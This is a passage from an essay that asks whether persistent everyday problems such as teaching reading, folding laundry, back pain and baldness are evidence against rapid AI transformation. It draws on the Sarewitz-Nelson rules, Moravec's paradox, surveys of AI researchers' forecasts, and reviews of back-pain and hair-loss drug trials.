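Vaccination meets all three rules. The dose itself does nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so vaccines work well even in the American health system, which Sarewitz and Nelson called "notoriously dysfunctional". The benefit is also easy to see. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, recalls that the United States had almost 58,000 cases of polio and more than 3,000 deaths in a single year in the early 1950s, and no cases in 2000. Vaccination meets the third rule because researchers have been improving on the first vaccine ever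 since people developed it more than two centuries ago, by trial and error and with some help from folk wisdom.

Nothing comparable exists for teaching children to read. Sarewitz and Nelson wrote that no method had been dominant for long or in many places, and that there was no compelling evidence that results had improved, even over a century. Yet most adults can read, and many parents have taught a child some reading, while very few people could make a vaccine. If problems that are easy for people were always solved first, schools would have perfected the teaching of reading long before doctors eradicated smallpox.

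A simple technology can be harder to evaluate than a complex one for the same disease. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Vaccine Exception* contrasts vaccines with masks. A mask is much simpler, but how much it helps depends on what it's made of, how and where people wear it, how far apart they stand and how the virus travels through the air. Even a vaccine can lose some of its advantage under the second rule. Pielke points out that people of his generation have probably never seen anyone with polio, so their willingness to vaccinate may depend more on trust in public health than on any benefit they can observe.

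Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that a technology can fail despite meeting the rules and can succeed without meeting them. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory to draw on or a standard technique to improve, and his first results came partly by chance. Almudi and colleagues would still use the rules to screen candidate technologies. Experts would score each technology between 0 and 1 on each rule, and a formula would combine the scores, giving zero overall if any score was zero. A committee using this method in Volta's day might well have turned down the battery. The rules therefore seem better at explaining why a problem has lasted than at predicting that it will last longer.

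Such an explanation weakens the everyday-problems argument. If a problem is unsolved because nobody can isolate its cause or agree on a measure of success, it could stay unsolved however fast technology advances elsewhere, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Back pain, baldness and exam grading each fail to meet the rules in a different way.

Children take years to learn to read, so a transformative AI with a new teaching method would have to wait years to find out how well it worked. This would be true even if, as a sceptic could reply, the rules describe human researchers and such an AI would find causes that people had missed. Poor reading would then be one of the later problems to be solved, and its persistence today would be little evidence against a coming transformation.

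### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Moravec's paradox is the more general observation that much of what people find easy is hard for machines, and vice versa. It has at least three explanations.

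Moravec's own explanation was that natural selection has been improving animals' sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent. People pick up a cup without noticing how much their brains are doing, and they find algebra hard because their brains are not built for it. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and it has exceptions. Recognising a face is a very old skill, yet phones now do it routinely, so how long ago a skill evolved is only a rough guide to how soon a machine will have it.

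Another explanation is the supply of training data. LLMs learn mostly from text, and people have written a vast amount about mathematics, law and history but very little about how firmly to grip a wet plate. Nelson's 2002 paper distinguishes two kinds of know-how in heart surgery. Textbooks and journals can store the articulated kind. The tacit kind guides the surgeon's fingers, but the surgeon may be unable to put it into words, so other doctors have to learn it by watching and imitating. An LLM's training text contains a great deal of articulated know-how and hardly any that is tacit.

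The third explanation is that a computer can check some answers automatically. A program that plays the board game Go can play against itself, and the rules of the game decide who won. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) estimated that DeepMind's program AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. Software can likewise verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so an AI can try thousands of proofs and learn from the ones that pass. This is the purest form of the sharp feedback that Nelson thought drove progress. Checking whether a robot has folded a shirt properly is easy too, but each attempt takes real time, and someone or something has to crumple the shirt again before the next one.

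Like the everyday-problems argument, the paradox is persuasive partly because its examples are selected. People remember the cases where humans and machines differ most, and don't mention the many tasks that are easy for both, like adding three and four, or those that are hard for both, like settling P versus NP. The paradox gives a reason to distrust any ranking of tasks by how hard people find them, including the sceptic's, but it doesn't imply that machines will first solve the problems people find hardest.

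### The order experts expected and the order that came

Surveys of AI researchers make it possible to check one such ranking. Yudkowsky drew on the first survey, in which Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers in May and June 2016 when AI would be able to do various tasks. Between 30 and 45 of them considered each of the four tasks discussed here. Each person's answers gave a few points on a curve showing the probability that AI could do the task by a given time. Grace and colleagues averaged these curves and reported when the average reached 50%.

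In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran a larger survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They questioned 2,778 researchers and got around 250 estimates for each task. Each approximate date in the table is the year of the survey plus the forecast number of years.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 5.6 years (2022) | within 10 years |
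| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 9.6 years (2026) | within 10 years |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | 33.8 years (2050) | within 10 years |
| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 43.4 years (2059) | 22 years (2045) |
| Solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | not asked | 27 years (2050) |

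The 2016 forecasts roughly follow how difficult the tasks are for a person, with easier tasks expected sooner. Many teenagers can fold laundry, fewer can write good history essays, and hardly anyone can prove publishable theorems. No respondent had to rank the tasks, and different people answered about different ones, so the order appears only when the answers are compared.

Chatbots were writing competent school essays by 2023, about three years ahead of the 2016 forecast. By then the researchers had also moved their forecast for the Putnam from about 2050 to 2033 at the latest, but they still expected research mathematics to take decades. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they named jobs in computing and mathematics more often than jobs in any other category.

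Less than three years later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The 2023 survey had used a Millennium Prize problem as the example for its hardest task, and AI solved one about 24 years ahead of the forecast. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

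Scores on tests rose just as quickly. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, with answers a computer can check. The writer Benjamin Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters did, had predicted that models would solve 32% of it by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress.

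The 2016 milestone for research mathematics required AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and also to come up with the theorems itself. Whether AI has met the second requirement is still open to argument. People posed the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis long before any AI worked on them, and solving famous problems doesn't demonstrate the separate skill of choosing a question worth asking. Still, the two results are far more difficult than those in most papers in good journals.

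Laundry is the exception. The forecast date of 2022 passed without a robot that could keep up with a shop worker at folding clothes, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 still expected one sometime in the coming decade. They thought it would be 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house. Robot makers have since filmed their machines folding clothes, but a few successful folds on film fall far short of the survey's standard, which is a typical employee's quality and speed. General-purpose robots are not yet a normal household appliance.

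The forecasters have a partial defence on laundry. The 2023 survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not any would. Perhaps a large enough effort would have produced an excellent laundry robot by now. If so, laundry remains unsolved because companies saw more value in other projects. That explanation doesn't help the everyday-problems argument either, because a problem that lasts through lack of effort is little evidence of what technology could do.

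Changing the wording of a question can double a forecast. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked for the probability of AI outdoing people at every task by certain years put the 50% point 34 years away. Others, who were asked for the year in which the probability would reach a certain level, put it 17 years away. But in 2016 the forecast for research mathematics was nearly eight times as long as the forecast for laundry, which is too large a difference to blame on wording.

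The 2016 AI forecasts gave laundry folding a lead time of about 38 years over research mathematics. When 2022 came and people were still folding their own clothes, the natural conclusion was that AI would not do serious mathematics until about 2060, which was wrong by more than thirty years. Those forecasts came from AI specialists, and a layman's sense that baldness or back pain should be solved early is based on much less expertise.

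### Whether success in mathematics will carry over

Sceptics can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that mathematics may be the kind of problem that suits today's AI, because a computer can check the answers, while most of economic life is not like that. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, by a blogger who stopped believing that AI would soon bring disaster, makes this case. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, could play itself a billion times and collect points whenever it won, but the blogger notes that "Almost nothing in real life looks like this!" The blogger expected AI to be superhuman at some well-specified tasks and poor at many others, with no general ability to deal with messy problems. Piper gives a similar explanation of why AI has not cured cancer.

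Nelson's work gives the reply some support. If know-how advances where feedback is sharp, we should expect AI to master mathematics early and to progress much more slowly in teaching, management and the rehabilitation of criminals, where he saw little improvement. If AI's failure to fold shirts is poor evidence that it can't do mathematics, the reply's lesson about ordering also counts against optimists, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be poor evidence that AI can fold a shirt.

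One of the blogger's readers countered that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, would eventually produce general abilities such as creativity, because they help with so many different tasks. The reader pointed out that human intelligence evolved because it was useful in general, and that Einstein's work on relativity was a by-product. The blogger was unpersuaded and thought that reinforcement learning sounded "more like a magical invocation than an actual argument" for AGI being imminent. The reader's argument does show that skills can spread beyond the tasks that produced them, but only evidence can show whether they will spread from proofs to housework.

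Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation for what AI does well. AI learned to write passable school essays years before it did research mathematics, even though a program can verify a proof but not the quality of a history essay. Having plenty of text to learn from seems to have been enough. Messy tasks that people have written about at length may therefore be within reach too, but this reasoning doesn't extend to tasks that leave little written record.

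Finding a proof also involves some messy work. A computer can check a finished proof, but no program can certify that an approach is promising before anyone has carried it through. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes must have abandoned many ideas and pursued others without such a check. That judgement might transfer to fields where nothing can be checked. But an agent that can always test its final answer doesn't need good judgement, because it can keep trying until something passes.

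More direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. As Deep Dish reports, METR found in 2025 that agents succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. They did worse on messier tasks, which more closely resembled real work, and METR's researchers acknowledged that their test tasks differed systematically from real ones. But performance on the messy tasks was improving too. The blogger was struck that the same agents still struggled to order a burrito. By late 2026 agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, could send email and make purchases through a user's accounts.

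Ordering lunch is much simpler than raising a child or running a school, so these improvements don't refute the sceptic. A forecast depends on how far progress on messy tasks lags behind progress on checkable ones. If AI reaches a given level on messy tasks a year or two after reaching it on checkable ones, the sceptic's distinction is real but implies only a short delay. If the lag is twenty years, or grows as the tasks get messier, AI could keep solving famous problems in mathematics for a long time before daily life changed much.

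## Back pain, a problem without one cause or a clear measure

Researchers have to ask patients whether their backs have stopped hurting, because no instrument can check this the way a computer can check a proof. In most cases researchers also don't know what is causing the pain, so they can't check whether a treatment has removed the cause.

Low back pain is pain between the lower ribs and the groin. *Global burden of occupational ergonomic factor-induced low back pain, 1990~2021* reports that an estimated 629 million people had it in 2021, with a plausible range of 552 to 701 million, up from about 378 million in 1990. The 2021 estimate comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much illness each condition causes. *Global Trends in Risk Factors for Low Back Pain* cites a forecast of 843 million by 2050. Low back pain causes more years lived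 with disability, a measure of time spent ill weighted by severity, than any other condition. It accounted for 7.7% of the world total in 2021, according to *The burden of low back pain and predictions in Asia–Pacific region, 1990–2021*.

The number of people with back pain rose by 20% between 2010 and 2021, mostly because populations grew and aged. The age-adjusted rate of disability from back pain fell by 2.4% over the same period, so a person of a given age was about as likely to be disabled by it in 2021 as in 2010. Sceptics are right that back pain remains unsolved.

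### One name for many conditions

Looking for one cure for back pain is a little like looking for one cure for fever, which doctors treat differently depending on whether malaria or pneumonia causes it. *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain* covers herniated discs, narrowing of the spinal canal, arthritis in the small joints of the spine, pain from the joints between the spine and the pelvis, muscle pain, and inflammation from ankylosing spondylitis. A treatment for one of these may not help another, since a drug that reduces inflammation, for example, will not widen a narrowed spinal canal.

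For most patients, doctors cannot say which of these is causing the pain, if any. Between 80% and 90% of low back pain is "non-specific", meaning it has no immediately identifiable cause, according to BMJ Group's *And pain relief only marginally better than placebo, pooled data analysis shows*. Tsai, Fin and colleagues (2025) put the share at about 90% in *Update on Non-surgical Treatments for Lumbar Pain*.

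Non-specific back pain may well be several undiscovered conditions under one label, which would make a good treatment hard to recognise. Suppose a drug lowered pain by four points on a ten-point scale in one patient out of ten and did nothing for the other nine. The average benefit in a trial would be 0.4 points, and most doctors would dismiss the drug. Researchers would miss a treatment that was very effective for some patients unless they could identify those patients beforehand.

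The label "non-specific" also makes medicine look less successful than it is. Once doctors find that a tumour or an infection is causing someone's pain, they treat the cancer or infection, and the case no longer counts as non-specific. The expert consensus leaves out such patients and those with fresh fractures. But non-specific cases still make up 80% to 90% of the total, so doctors can't have explained very many cases.

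### What scans can and cannot show

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) gives detailed pictures of the discs, the pads that cushion the bones of the spine. A worn or bulging disc in a patient with a sore back looks like an obvious culprit. But Waleed Brinjikji and colleagues pooled 33 articles that reported scans of 3,110 people with no back pain, and found the same wear in many of them. *The usage of a modified straight-leg raise neurodynamic test and hamstring flexibility* gives their figures:

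| Finding in people without pain | At age 20 | At age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Disc degeneration | 37% | 96% |
| Disc bulge | 30% | 84% |
| Disc protrusion | 29% | 43% |
| Tear in a disc's outer ring | 19% | 29% |

Nearly every eighty-year-old has worn discs, so finding them in one who has back pain explains almost nothing about the pain. Scans are more informative for younger patients. *Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain* reports that, in adults aged 50 or under, bulging discs and some other changes are more common in people with back pain than in people without it.

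The same review gives figures for the high-intensity zone, a small bright spot that sometimes appears in a disc on MRI. A meta-analysis of 25 studies with 5,889 patients found that the spot has a likelihood ratio of 4.52 when present and 0.58 when absent. If a doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that a disc is causing the pain, seeing the spot raises that to 75%, and not seeing it lowers it to 28%. The spot is useful evidence, but in this example a quarter of the patients who have it would still have pain from another source. The 40% is an invented starting figure, and a lower one would give lower results.

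To test how well scans detect disc pain, researchers also need to know which patients really have it, and this is hard to establish. Many of the studies rely on discography, in which a doctor injects fluid into a disc and asks whether this reproduces the patient's usual pain, so even the standard for judging the scans depends on what patients report.

### How researchers measure pain

In most trials, patients rate their pain by marking a point on a line or choosing a number from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain they can imagine). Two people with the same pain may give different scores. Random assignment deals with this by spreading stoical and sensitive patients evenly across the groups. But the scores are still noisy, because a bad night's sleep or a kind word from a nurse can change them without any change in the spine.

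Patients also get better on their own. Tsai and colleagues write that recent, or acute, back pain usually has a favourable outlook. People tend to see a doctor or join a trial when their pain is at its worst, so the next measurement is likely to be lower with or without treatment. Anyone who tries a remedy in a bad week will probably feel better a few weeks later and credit the remedy. Long-lasting pain can be far less likely to improve. *Discogenic Low Back Pain* describes a study that followed 131 patients with chronic disc pain for four years and found improvement rates of only 7.6% for pain and 5.2% for disability.

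Trials therefore compare the treatment with a placebo, a dummy version that patients cannot distinguish from the real one. The placebo group often improves a great deal. Some of this improvement is natural recovery, and some may come from expecting to get better. An ordinary trial can't separate the two. Van Lennep, Trossèl and colleagues (2021) began their review, *Placebo effects in low back pain*, by noting that nobody knew how large the true placebo effect was. To measure it, researchers have to add a group that receives neither the treatment nor the placebo.

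A placebo is much harder to design for a treatment that involves conversation than for a pill. In cognitive functional therapy, a physiotherapist works on patients' movement and on their beliefs and fears about their pain. De Lira, Meziat-Filho and colleagues tested it in Brazil's public health service in *Efficacy of Cognitive Functional Therapy for Pain Intensity and Disability*, giving some of their 152 patients a sham procedure instead. If patients see through the sham, their scores will partly reflect disappointment. But too much sympathetic attention during the sham may help them, which would make the real therapy look weaker than it is.

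### A painkiller that worked after surgery but not for sciatica

Suzetrigine, a drug from the American company Vertex, shows how these difficulties affect a promising treatment. It blocks NaV1.8, a channel that helps pain-sensing nerves carry their signals, so fewer signals reach the brain. It also lacks the addictive potential of opioids.

Suzetrigine reduced pain more than a placebo in people recovering from surgery. *Suzetrigine*, a review of the drug's trials, describes one trial with 1,118 people after a tummy tuck and another with 1,073 people after bunion removal. Both trials measured the total reduction in pain over 48 hours. On average over that time, the drug's advantage over the placebo was about 1 point out of 10 after the tummy tuck and 0.6 points after the bunion operation. It was no better than a standard combination of an opioid and paracetamol. The US Food and Drug Administration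 approved suzetrigine for acute pain in January 2025.

Vertex had also tried suzetrigine for sciatica (painful lumbosacral radiculopathy), in which a damaged nerve root in the lower back sends pain down the leg. Sciatica ought to be one of the easier kinds of back trouble to treat, because doctors have a good idea of where the pain comes from. In a mid-stage trial, researchers randomly assigned 218 patients to take the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor the staff knew who was taking which (Vertex, 2024). Average leg pain began at a little over 6 out of 10 and fell by 2.02 points with the drug and 1.98 with the placebo.

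Vertex announced that the trial had met its main goal, which was for patients on the drug to improve from their own starting point. Patients on the placebo also improved by that standard. The company had not designed the trial to compare the two groups statistically, but its published margins of error allow a rough comparison, which suggests that the drug's true advantage is unlikely to be more than about 0.6 points. An advantage within that limit could be as large as the one after bunion surgery, but most patients would not call it a cure.

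Vertex blamed the placebo response, which varied a lot between clinics. In the roughly 40% of clinics where placebo patients improved least, the drug group did about as well as it did elsewhere, so the gap between the groups was wider. Vertex took this as a sign that a better-designed trial might reveal a real effect. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if the drug did nothing. With only about 100 placebo patients spread over many clinics, some clinics will have had poor placebo results by chance, and choosing those clinics afterwards is another selection effect that is bound to make the drug look better.

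No larger trial has settled the matter. Vertex had planned one, but dropped the plan in August 2025, when the FDA would not agree to a single approval covering many kinds of nerve pain. Fierce Pharma's *Vertex narrows near-term development plan for Journavx after FDA naysays broad label* reports that the company chose to focus on nerve pain from diabetes. Its chief executive, Reshma Kewalramani, said that musculoskeletal pain was not among the highest priorities. In February, Vertex (2026) listed two late-stage trials of suzetrigine in diabetic nerve pain and none in sciatica. The drug is selling well for acute pain, and in November Vertex (2026) reported more than 750,000 prescriptions in three months, over four times as many as a year earlier. Suzetrigine blocks pain in a new way, but there is still no good evidence that it helps people with sciatica.

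### What 301 trials found

In March 2025, *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* published a review of non-invasive treatments for non-specific low back pain. The reviewers pooled 301 placebo-controlled trials of 56 treatments or combinations of treatments, from 44 countries. About three-quarters of the trials were in people with chronic pain.

Only about one treatment in ten worked. For acute pain, only a group of anti-inflammatory drugs that includes ibuprofen worked. For chronic pain, five treatments beat a placebo: exercise, spinal manipulation, taping, antidepressants, and drugs that act on the same receptor as chilli peppers. BMJ Group describes all these effects as small. In NeuRA's *Research finds only 1 in 10 treatments for low back pain effective*, Aidan Cashin, who led the review, called the results surprising and said that most of the treatments gave only marginally better relief than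 a placebo.

Some common remedies, including paracetamol and exercise for acute pain, did no better than a placebo. The evidence was inconclusive for many others, such as massage and acupuncture. Many trials were small, their results often disagreed, and the quality of the placebos varied. The reviewers rated their certainty as high for none of the comparisons, moderate for 16%, low for 36% and very low for 48%.

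So the review is better evidence that nobody has found a very effective treatment than that untested or poorly tested treatments are useless. It also measures only the benefit beyond a placebo. A patient who improves by three points after taking up exercise is still three points better off, even if two of those points would have come anyway.

A lack of research has not been the main obstacle. Cormack, in *Analgesic effects of non-surgical and non-interventional treatments for low back pain*, notes that the same group's 2008 review covered 76 trials of 34 treatments. Seventeen years later, the number of trials had roughly quadrupled, but the new review still found no treatment with reliable evidence of a large effect, which was consistent with the earlier review. Another two hundred small trials that study these patients without separating them by condition would probably end the same way.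 The reviewers called for large, high-quality trials, which would give firmer answers about average effects but would not by themselves show which patients have which condition.

### Physiotherapy by app

AI has already helped with one part of the problem, the wait for treatment. In 2024 more than 300,000 people in Britain were waiting for physiotherapy on the National Health Service (NHS), and 26% of them had waited more than three months, according to NHS Lothian's *UK's first AI physio clinic trialled by NHS to tackle wait times* (2024). Flok Health, a Cambridge company, offers same-day appointments through an app. Patients watch recorded video of a real physiotherapist, and the software responds automatically to the information they give. Future Care Capital describes the system as the first that British regulators have cleared as a medical device to assess and treat back pain fully automatically.

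The NHS tried the app on more than 1,000 of its staff in 2023, and then on the public in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough from February 2025. Health Tech World's *England’s first AI-run NHS physio clinic halves back pain waiting list* (2025) reports that more than 2,500 patients there used it. Waiting times for back pain in the region fell by 55% over a 12-week trial, according to Digital Health's *AI physio clinic more than halves NHS back pain waiting list*. The app handled more than 98% of its patients without passing them on to a person, which left physiotherapists more time for complicated cases. According to IT Brief UK, 80% of patients thought the experience was as good as or better than ordinary physiotherapy, and 78% rated it good or very good.

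These figures show that patients got help sooner and that most of them liked it, but they don't measure pain. Faster help matters a lot to someone who would otherwise have waited more than 18 weeks. In the BBC's *AI physio app halves wait list for back pain treatment*, one patient, Annys Bossom, said she was disappointed to be offered an app but found that "it really worked". The app may have helped her, but she might also have recovered without it. A same-day service is especially likely to get credit for natural recovery because it sees people soon after they seek help, while someone who has to wait 18 weeks may feel better before the first appointment. To find out whether the app relieves pain, researchers would have to assign patients at random to the app or to something else and compare their pain scores.

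Even if the app were as good as a human physiotherapist, it would deliver treatments with small benefits. Exercise works only slightly better than a placebo for chronic pain and no better for acute pain. Software can make that help cheap and immediately available to everyone who wants it without relieving most of their pain.

### What the persistence of back pain is evidence of

Non-specific back pain lacks both the known cause and the uncontroversial measure of success that Sarewitz and Nelson's rules require. For obesity, appetite hormones provided the cause and bathroom scales provided the measure.

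The persistence of back pain is therefore good evidence about how well the spine and pain are understood, but very weak evidence about computing. With a computer a million times faster, the reviewers would still have had the same 301 trials to work with. A program might find a pattern in MRI scans that radiologists have missed, but to learn it, the program would need thousands of scans from patients whose source of pain was already known. For most patients, nobody can identify the source. This shortage would exist whether or not a transformative technology was near, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

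Sceptics do have a good case against the more ambitious claim, made by some optimists, that AI will speed up all of science and not only the fields with clear feedback. If that claim is right, AI should help researchers find the causes of pain and invent better ways to measure it, so ignorance of the causes could not explain a lack of progress indefinitely. Trials are not especially slow either. The suzetrigine trial followed its patients for 12 weeks, so a treatment that reduced pain by four points would show a clear effect within months of its first proper test. Back pain is also the world's leading cause of disability, so it would be odd if a general acceleration of science brought no progress on it.

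Even without a cure, a blood test or scan that sorted patients with non-specific back pain into groups that respond to different treatments would be a real advance, as would a drug that beat a placebo by two points in a large trial. The new weight-loss drugs might also prevent some cases, because obesity is a growing cause of disability from back pain, according to *Global Trends in Risk Factors for Low Back Pain*. That would be welcome, but it would not require understanding the pain any better, and it is not the kind of progress the optimists have promised.

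AI has only recently become good enough at research for its effect on medicine to be a fair test, so the lack of results on back pain in 2026 is weak evidence against rapid transformation. If AI had been doing much of the world's biomedical research for ten years and doctors still could not identify a cause in 80% to 90% of back pain cases, it would be hard to maintain that AI speeds up all of science. It might still have transformed the economy by speeding up some parts of science.

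## Baldness, where the market is large and the trials are slow

Doctors understand baldness much better than back pain. They know what causes the common male form, and researchers can test a treatment by counting hairs. The drug company Cosmo estimates that about 65 million American men have pattern hair loss and that 43 million of them are treating it or looking for a treatment, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. Yet American regulators have not approved a new drug for the condition in almost 30 years, which suggests that demand alone is not enough to produce a solution.

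Nelson doubted that money could explain why some problems get solved and others don't, and baldness partly supports him. But a large market does not guarantee a large research budget. Pelage Pharmaceuticals, a Los Angeles company with about a dozen employees, had raised only about $34 million before it could show investors mid-stage results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taking Root* (2026). It then raised $120 million. Men had wanted more hair long before investors put this much money into growing it. Reid Waldman, who runs the rival company Veradermics, said that sales of the new weight-loss drugs helped convince him that "hair loss could be the next weight loss".

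### How a follicle shrinks

Each hair grows out of a follicle, a small pocket in the skin. A healthy scalp follicle grows a hair for several years, rests for a few months, sheds the hair and starts again. Pattern hair loss, or androgenetic alopecia, disrupts this cycle in four steps:

1. The body turns some of its testosterone into a stronger hormone, dihydrotestosterone (DHT).
2. DHT attaches to receptors on the follicles. Some men inherit follicles that are especially sensitive to it, mostly on the top and front of the head.
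3. In those follicles the growth phase gets shorter, and the follicle itself shrinks.
4. Each new hair is therefore shorter and thinner than the last, until the follicle produces only fine down or nothing visible.

Baldness may affect up to 80% of men at some point in their lives, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Ein gewaltiger Boom bei Haarwuchsmitteln steht in den Startlöchern*. A bald scalp still contains follicle stem cells, which start each new cycle of hair growth, so regrowing hair there is biologically plausible.

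### What men can buy today

Both approved drugs began as treatments for other conditions. The US approved minoxidil for high blood pressure in 1979, and it went on sale as the hair treatment Rogaine in 1988. It helps hair grow only while the patient keeps using it. Some doctors also prescribe it as a pill, which causes hair growth in unwanted places in about 24% of patients and, rarely, fluid buildup around the heart.

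Finasteride reached the market in 1992 for enlarged prostates and in 1997 for hair loss. It reduces how much DHT the body makes, so it acts on the cause of follicle shrinkage. But it lowers DHT throughout the body, and researchers have linked it to erection problems and loss of libido. American regulators have approved it only for men.

Christina Weng, a dermatologist and Pelage's chief medical officer, says in BioSpace's *‘We’re Scientists’* that these drugs take a long time to produce minimal results, if any, and that a patient may need a year or more to learn that one has failed. Although she has a competing product to sell, the long wait is not in dispute.

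In a hair transplant, a surgeon moves follicles from the back and sides of the head, where DHT does them little harm, to the bald area. The moved follicles usually keep growing. A transplant can look very good, but it costs thousands of euros and creates no new follicles, so a man with few left to move cannot get a full head of hair.

It is fair to call baldness unsolved by a strict standard, because no treatment reliably restores a bald man's hair. But for decades, some men who start treatment early have been able to keep much of their hair, so by a looser standard the problem is partly solved.

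### Why a better drug has taken so long

Knowing why hair falls out is not enough to restore it. Drugs that block DHT can stop follicles from shrinking and revive some that have shrunk, but European Biotechnology notes that they do nothing where baldness is long-standing or the follicles are no longer active. Baldness satisfies one of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules, that success should be clearly measurable. It fails their rule that the technology should embody the link between the problem's cause and its solution, because removing the hormone removes the cause of further loss but leaves most of the old damage in place.

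Laboratory animals are also a poor guide. Mice do not develop male pattern baldness, and their fur grows in very different cycles from human scalp hair, so a drug that gives a shaved mouse a thick coat may do nothing for a man. Researchers often need a human trial to find out.

Those trials have to show that a drug is very safe, because baldness does no physical harm and a patient may take the drug for decades. Diana Harbort, who runs Cosmo's dermatology division, told GEN that a "lifestyle drug" has to be really safe. A cancer patient might accept a drug that damages the heart in one person out of a thousand. If ten million healthy men took the same drug for their hair, ten thousand of them would have heart damage.

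The trials are also slow, because visible regrowth usually takes 6 to 12 months of treatment, according to BioSpace's *Pelage Pharmaceuticals Raises $120 Million To Grow Hair Loss Program*.

Alopecia areata, a much less common kind of hair loss, shows how much the biology matters. It occurs when the immune system attacks the hair follicles. American regulators approved baricitinib, one of a class of drugs that dampen immune signals, for severe cases in adults in 2022 and extended the approval to patients aged 12 and over in September 2026 (Derman, 2026, *7 Dermatology Headlines You Missed in September 2026*). Researchers knew the cause and already had a kind of drug that could treat it, which helped these patients more than a huge market has helped men with ordinary baldness.

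### Clascoterone and the trouble with percentages

Clascoterone, a drug from Cosmo Pharmaceuticals that men rub into the scalp, blocks DHT at the follicle by competing for the same receptors. Hardly any of it reaches the rest of the body. Cosmo tested it in two identical trials with 1,465 men who had mild to moderate hair loss. Each man used either the drug or a placebo for six months without knowing which. Cosmo's *Cosmo Announces Breakthrough Phase III Topline Results* (2025) reported that hair counts improved 5.39 times as much with the drug as with the placebo in one trial, or "539 percent", and 1.68 times as much in the other.

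These are relative gains, so a patient can't tell from them how many hairs to expect. A ratio of 5.39 could mean a gain of about 11 hairs per square centimetre on the drug against two on placebo, or about 38 against seven. Cosmo didn't announce absolute counts with its six-month or 12-month results.

Ratios can also make a drug look much better in one trial than in another when it worked equally well in both, because the placebo groups had different results. Suppose the drug group in each trial gained ten more hairs per square centimetre than the placebo group. The ratio would be 5.39 if the placebo group had gained about 2.3 hairs and 1.68 if it had gained about 14.7.

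Two other companies have released absolute counts. TechnoDerma, a Chinese company, tested a solution called TDM-105795. Veradermics tested a slow-release minoxidil pill in more than 500 men, according to BioSpace's *Veradermics’ minoxidil pill improves hair coverage in men in Phase 3*.

| Treatment | Gain with the drug, hairs per cm² | Gain with placebo, hairs per cm² | Ratio | Extra hairs per cm² |
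|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minoxidil pill, twice a day | 36.4 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 29.8 |
| Minoxidil pill, once a day | 28.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 22.0 |
| TDM-105795, higher strength | 24.3 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| Clascoterone, better trial | not given | not given | 5.4 | unknown |
| Clascoterone, other trial | not given | not given | 1.7 | unknown |

According to GEN, Cosmo's trials mainly counted vellus hairs, which are up to 30 micrometres thick, and treated thicker hairs as a secondary measure. Fine hairs are a good sign that follicles are active, but they cover less scalp. The men's own ratings of their hair growth were less impressive than the headline figure. They were significantly better with clascoterone than with the placebo in one trial, but showed only a positive trend in the other.

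Cosmo then ran the trials for another six months with men who had reported a good response, again assigning them at random, either to continue with clascoterone or to switch to the dummy solution. Cosmo Pharmaceuticals' *Phase III 12-Month Data for Clascoterone 5% Topical Solution Confirm Positive Safety* (2026) reports that those who continued kept gaining hair, and that their improvement was 2.39 times that of the men who switched. The men who switched lost some of what they had gained. Because this stage left out everyone who had not responded, its results are a poor guide to how the average man would do. They do show that men would have to use clascoterone indefinitely, as they do minoxidil, to keep all the hair they gain.

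Side effects were about as common with clascoterone as without it, which may be the drug's main advantage over finasteride. Cosmo plans to apply for American approval in early 2027. Investors seem less excited than they were. According to Bilanz's *Haarwuchs-Markt* (2026), Cosmo's shares almost doubled to 124.50 Swiss francs between December 2025 and March 2026, but had fallen to 57.90 by late September, below their price before the first results.

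The minoxidil pill has the better published results. In the trial shown in the table, 68.7% of the men taking it twice a day said their hair coverage had improved or much improved, compared with 15% on placebo. Refractor's *Hair-loss pill passes critical test with 80% success rate* reports similar hair counts from an earlier trial with 519 men, 33 per square centimetre against 7.3. The pill, one of the most promising new baldness treatments of 2026, is a better way of delivering a drug from 1979.

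### PP405 and an antibody designed with AI

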